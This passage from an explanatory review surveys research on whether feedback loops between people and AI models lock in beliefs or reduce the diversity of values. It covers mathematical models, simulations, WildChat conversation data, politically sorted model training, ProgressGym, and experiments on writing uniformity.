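*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the loop mathematically. One AI system advises a group of people who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps making her own measurements, which contain random errors. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and announces the result, which each person then combines with her own measurements. She treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes her own, so she counts her earlier opinion twice. The AI then learns from these updated estimates.

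The outcome depends on three quantities:

- N − 1 is the number of people (N also counts the AI);
- λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate;
- λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's estimate.

Everyone's estimate converges on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less. Above 1, the group settles on a false estimate and grows increasingly confident in it. With 100 people, this happens once the weights in both directions are just above 0.1.

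This example simplifies the model and uses invented numbers. A hundred people estimate how much a method of slaughter makes fish suffer, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the true answer is 60. Everyone gets one new piece of evidence per round. For the first ten rounds it comes from flawed studies that suggest 30, and after that it correctly suggests 60. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of 0.1. If people give the AI a weight of 0.08, each round feeds their previous opinions back to them at 0.8 times their former strength (100 × 0.1 × 0.08). If they give it a weight of 0.12, the multiplier is 1.2.

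| | People give the AI a weight of 0.08 | People give the AI a weight of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after 10 rounds | 30 | 30 |
| Estimate after 20 rounds | 42 | 33 |
| Estimate after 100 rounds | 57 | 35 |
| Estimate in the long run | 60 | 35 |

With the higher weight, the early studies keep about 84 per cent of the influence no matter how much good evidence arrives later. By round 30, each person is as confident as if she had seen nearly 7,000 pieces of evidence, though the whole group has collected only 3,000.

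The mathematical result shows only that the final estimate will not be exactly right. In the original model, people's errors are independent and partly cancel out, so a large group might still settle very close to the truth. In the illustration, the estimate ends up far from the truth because the early studies share a flaw. Moral beliefs may well have the same problem, since people in one society tend to share blind spots.

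Fixed weights would also put any large enough population above the threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that people usually give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, so a poll of five million may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. They also leave out forces that could break the loop, such as fact-checking.

A longer gap between model versions would not change the size of the echo, so it would not prevent lock-in by itself. A delay before people start using the AI could help more. If the AI in the illustration had arrived after 100 rounds, people would have started from an average of 57 and could not have settled below that level.

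AI-free zones could also help by letting developers train models on opinions that people formed without AI. In a related result, *LLM Biases* (2026) finds that long-run diversity in product recommendations depends on how much of the data reflects users' own preferences and how much comes from AI agents acting for them. But a model trained only on opinions formed without AI would miss anything people had rightly learned from AI.

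### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people and the authority that advised them. The topics, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations, came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each round, the authority read everyone's beliefs and announced a summary, then the simulated people revised their views.

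On all four topics, the simulated people's views converged near one extreme. On one topic, their average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple averaging would have left it near 0.5, so the language model itself probably contributed to the shift. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would behave.

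Studies of AI-only groups may also overstate the narrowing of views. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while groups of people and AI combined creativity and diversity better.

For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They used AI to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main diversity score is higher when two randomly chosen concepts usually sit farther apart in the tree, as salmon welfare and church music might. They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion.

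| What Qiu and colleagues tested | What they found |
|---|---|
| Trend in GPT-4 conversations | Diversity fell |
| Trend in GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations | Diversity rose for moral, political and religious concepts but fell for all concepts together |
| Change in trend when a new version replaced an old one | The trend turned downwards at all three switches on the main score, less consistently on other scores |
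| Effect of new versions on the most active 1 per cent of users | Diversity was lower on all six scores, but only two results were statistically significant |

The increases are hard to explain if the loop always narrows people's interests. The researchers suggest that users may have learned to take advantage of the models' versatility. People may also have used the cheaper and the stronger model for different tasks, though the researchers doubt that this explains the gap on moral and political concepts.

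Changes in who used the service also make the results harder to interpret. People who found the models unhelpful may have left, which could explain why diversity rose with use among light users but fell among heavy ones. The regression on the most active users accounts for differences between individuals, and its results were mostly weak. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet sure why the drops occurred.

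Even a real drop in diversity after a new release would not establish the whole loop. A new version could change what people ask because it writes differently or has new abilities, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. The scores also measure only which subjects people raise, not what they think about them. If a thousand people who used to ask about many moral issues now ask only about abortion, diversity falls even if they disagree about abortion as much as before.

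*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for a similar loop in forecasting. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' errors closely matched the biases of language models, with a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models had inherited those biases from people. After the release, the correlation fell to −0.28, though a strong loop should have kept it high. Forecasters may have noticed the models' biases and corrected for them. They could also see which predictions came true, but people who ask an AI about ethics get no such feedback.

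### Separate audiences, separate models

The loop could also create several camps instead of one consensus. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If each company learns mainly from its own users, the models may drift apart and attract users whose politics differ even more.

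To test the learning step, the researchers trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One copy in each pair received feedback from an audience that was 90 per cent Democrats, and the other from an audience that was 90 per cent Republicans. On survey questions that neither copy had seen, the two copies gave different answers 12 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Some of these differences may have been random, but in every run they leaned in the expected political direction. In a smaller test, training both copies on feedback from the whole population reduced disagreement from 32 per cent to 4 per cent.

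This creates a problem for the fish committee's second brief. If companies pool their users' feedback, their systems may become too similar for a second brief to add much. If each company learns only from its own users, the two briefs may disagree but only reflect what each company's users already think.

Developers, as well as users, may cause narrowing. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values GPT models express have clustered more tightly with each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Training base models to follow instructions also narrowed the range of values, so developers' methods explain at least part of the narrowing.

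### Teaching AI to follow moral change

An AI that fixes the values of its time in place might be less dangerous if it could learn how values change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, collected texts written between 1221 and 2022 and used them to adapt Llama 3, a modern language model, to each of nine centuries. They made a small and a large version for each century and used these 18 models as stand-ins for people of the time. AI systems then faced three tasks:

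- In the first, the AI had to keep up with values as they changed from century to century.
- In the second, it had to anticipate the values of later centuries.
- In the third, the AI learned from the stand-ins, who in turn learned from the AI, and the researchers measured how far the stand-ins' values had moved towards those of later centuries.

One method retrained the AI on each new century's preferences. Another continued recent trends, so if approval of something had risen by ten points in the last century, it added another ten for the next. Neither was clearly better. On the third task, continuing the trend scored 39.0 at best, and retraining scored 38.6. The researchers called these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

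They also admitted that the stand-ins had a limited ability to reflect historical values. One likely reason is that Llama 3 had already learned from modern texts, so the thirteenth-century model was a modern model with further training on medieval texts. Another problem is that the scoring treats later values as better, so a system that correctly predicted a century of growing cruelty would have scored well.

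*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which Qiu also led, followed a year later and studied records of real use instead of historical stand-ins. In July 2026, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero at Google DeepMind, studied changing values with a more abstract model. Each simulated person has an assistant that keeps a record of her values. As circumstances change, she learns from experience, but the assistant pulls her back towards the values it has recorded.

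If circumstances change at a steady rate and everyone adapts together, their equations imply that people's values trail behind by

(rate of change ÷ speed of human learning) × (1 + strength of the assistant's pull ÷ speed at which it updates its record).

Suppose the rate of change is 0.01 and the speed of human learning is 0.1. Without an assistant, values trail by 0.1. An assistant with a pull of 0.2 that updates its record at a speed of 0.05 raises the gap to 0.5. If it updates ten times faster, the gap is 0.14. In this steady case, values lag but keep changing as long as people keep learning from experience. Tomašev and colleagues likewise conclude that an assistant that adapts carries less risk of lock-in than one that doesn't.

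In this model, the best values are those that work best in current conditions, and these values need not be morally good. An abolitionist in a slaveholding society would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social pressure can be a moral necessity.

### Moral AI and selfish people

An AI that makes people behave better could still reduce the number of good people. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) shows how this might happen in a mathematical game where two strangers each choose to cooperate or cheat. In the paper's example, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other person gets nothing.

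Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Cooperative people also value mutual cooperation for its own sake, but they cheat if they expect the other person to cheat. Nobody can tell which kind of person a stranger is, so without AI nobody cooperates unless at least half the population is cooperative.

In this version of the model, everyone acts through an AI agent. A person can choose an ordinary agent or a moral one that cannot cheat, and the other side can see her choice. Choosing the moral agent proves that she will cooperate, which makes other cooperative people willing to cooperate too. If 40 per cent of the population is cooperative, the model implies that 70 per cent of those cooperative people will use the moral agent.

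| Population with 40 per cent cooperative people | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Everyone, without moral AI | 1.00 |
| Cooperative people, with moral AI available | 1.31 |
| Selfish people, with moral AI available | 2.12 |

Both groups gain, but selfish people gain more because they can cheat anyone whose agent can't cheat back. Ao and Wu assume that whichever kind of person earns more becomes more common. The cooperative share therefore falls from 40 per cent towards one sixth, the point at which people stop using the moral agent. Without moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40 per cent, though the cooperative people would have gone on cheating.

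This is a theoretical result, and it depends on several assumptions:

- People meet at random and can't refuse to deal with each other.
- They can usually see which kind of agent the other person uses.
- The moral agent cooperates with everyone, including known cheats.
- People's moral attitudes spread according to how much they earn, and nobody changes her mind because of an argument.

If people may refuse to deal with anyone who uses an ordinary agent, everyone might choose the moral one and earn 3. Selfish people would then have no advantage, and the erosion would stop. Ao and Wu show that less favourable outcomes remain possible even with this option. Their model gives no reason to expect decline when an AI only supplies arguments, as in the fish committee, because the model doesn't include persuasion. It is more relevant to handoff, where AI systems would control people's conduct and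 might let their motives weaken.

### Similar writing, different causes

Experiments on writing give more direct evidence of uniformity, though they rarely concern moral views. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked people to write short stories or explain strange events, such as stars vanishing from the sky one by one. People blamed aliens, a cloud or an artist erasing an illusion. The example explanations from AI all involved some form of dark matter.

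When people relied on a single model to write or edit their answers, quality generally rose, but the answers became more alike as more people used it. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, explanations were more diverse than those people wrote alone, while stories were slightly less diverse. Drawing on five models and a range of personas also preserved more diversity in most settings. The researchers estimated the effect of wider use by mixing answers from separate groups, not by observing AI spread through a real population.

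An AI that asks questions may even make people's ideas more diverse. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which people's ideas were more varied after a conversation with such an AI than before it. This supports letting committee members question an AI and write their own reasons, rather than letting it draft their speeches.

People who write in similar words may still think differently. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a study of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, who found that language models made writing more uniform but left its core content the same. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) warns, however, that automated measures may miss differences that human readers would notice.

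People can also converge because they have improved. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) cites a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI analysis. Their play got better while their opening moves became more alike, probably in part because they dropped weak openings.

A diversity score can't distinguish agreement on the truth from a shared mistake. In an invented example, 100 people are evenly divided among four beliefs about how fish farms slaughter their fish, and only one belief is true. The chance that two randomly chosen people disagree is 75 per cent. If 85 people come to share one belief and the rest are evenly divided among the other three, the chance falls to 27 per cent, whether inspection records persuaded the 85 of the truth or a false rumour misled them.

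People can agree without being locked in, so researchers should also test how they respond to new evidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters chatbot answers for randomly chosen users. After a few months, researchers could show every participant a sound new study of pain in fish. If people who had received the usual answers changed their views less than those who had received altered ones, that would be much better evidence of lock-in than a fall in diversity.
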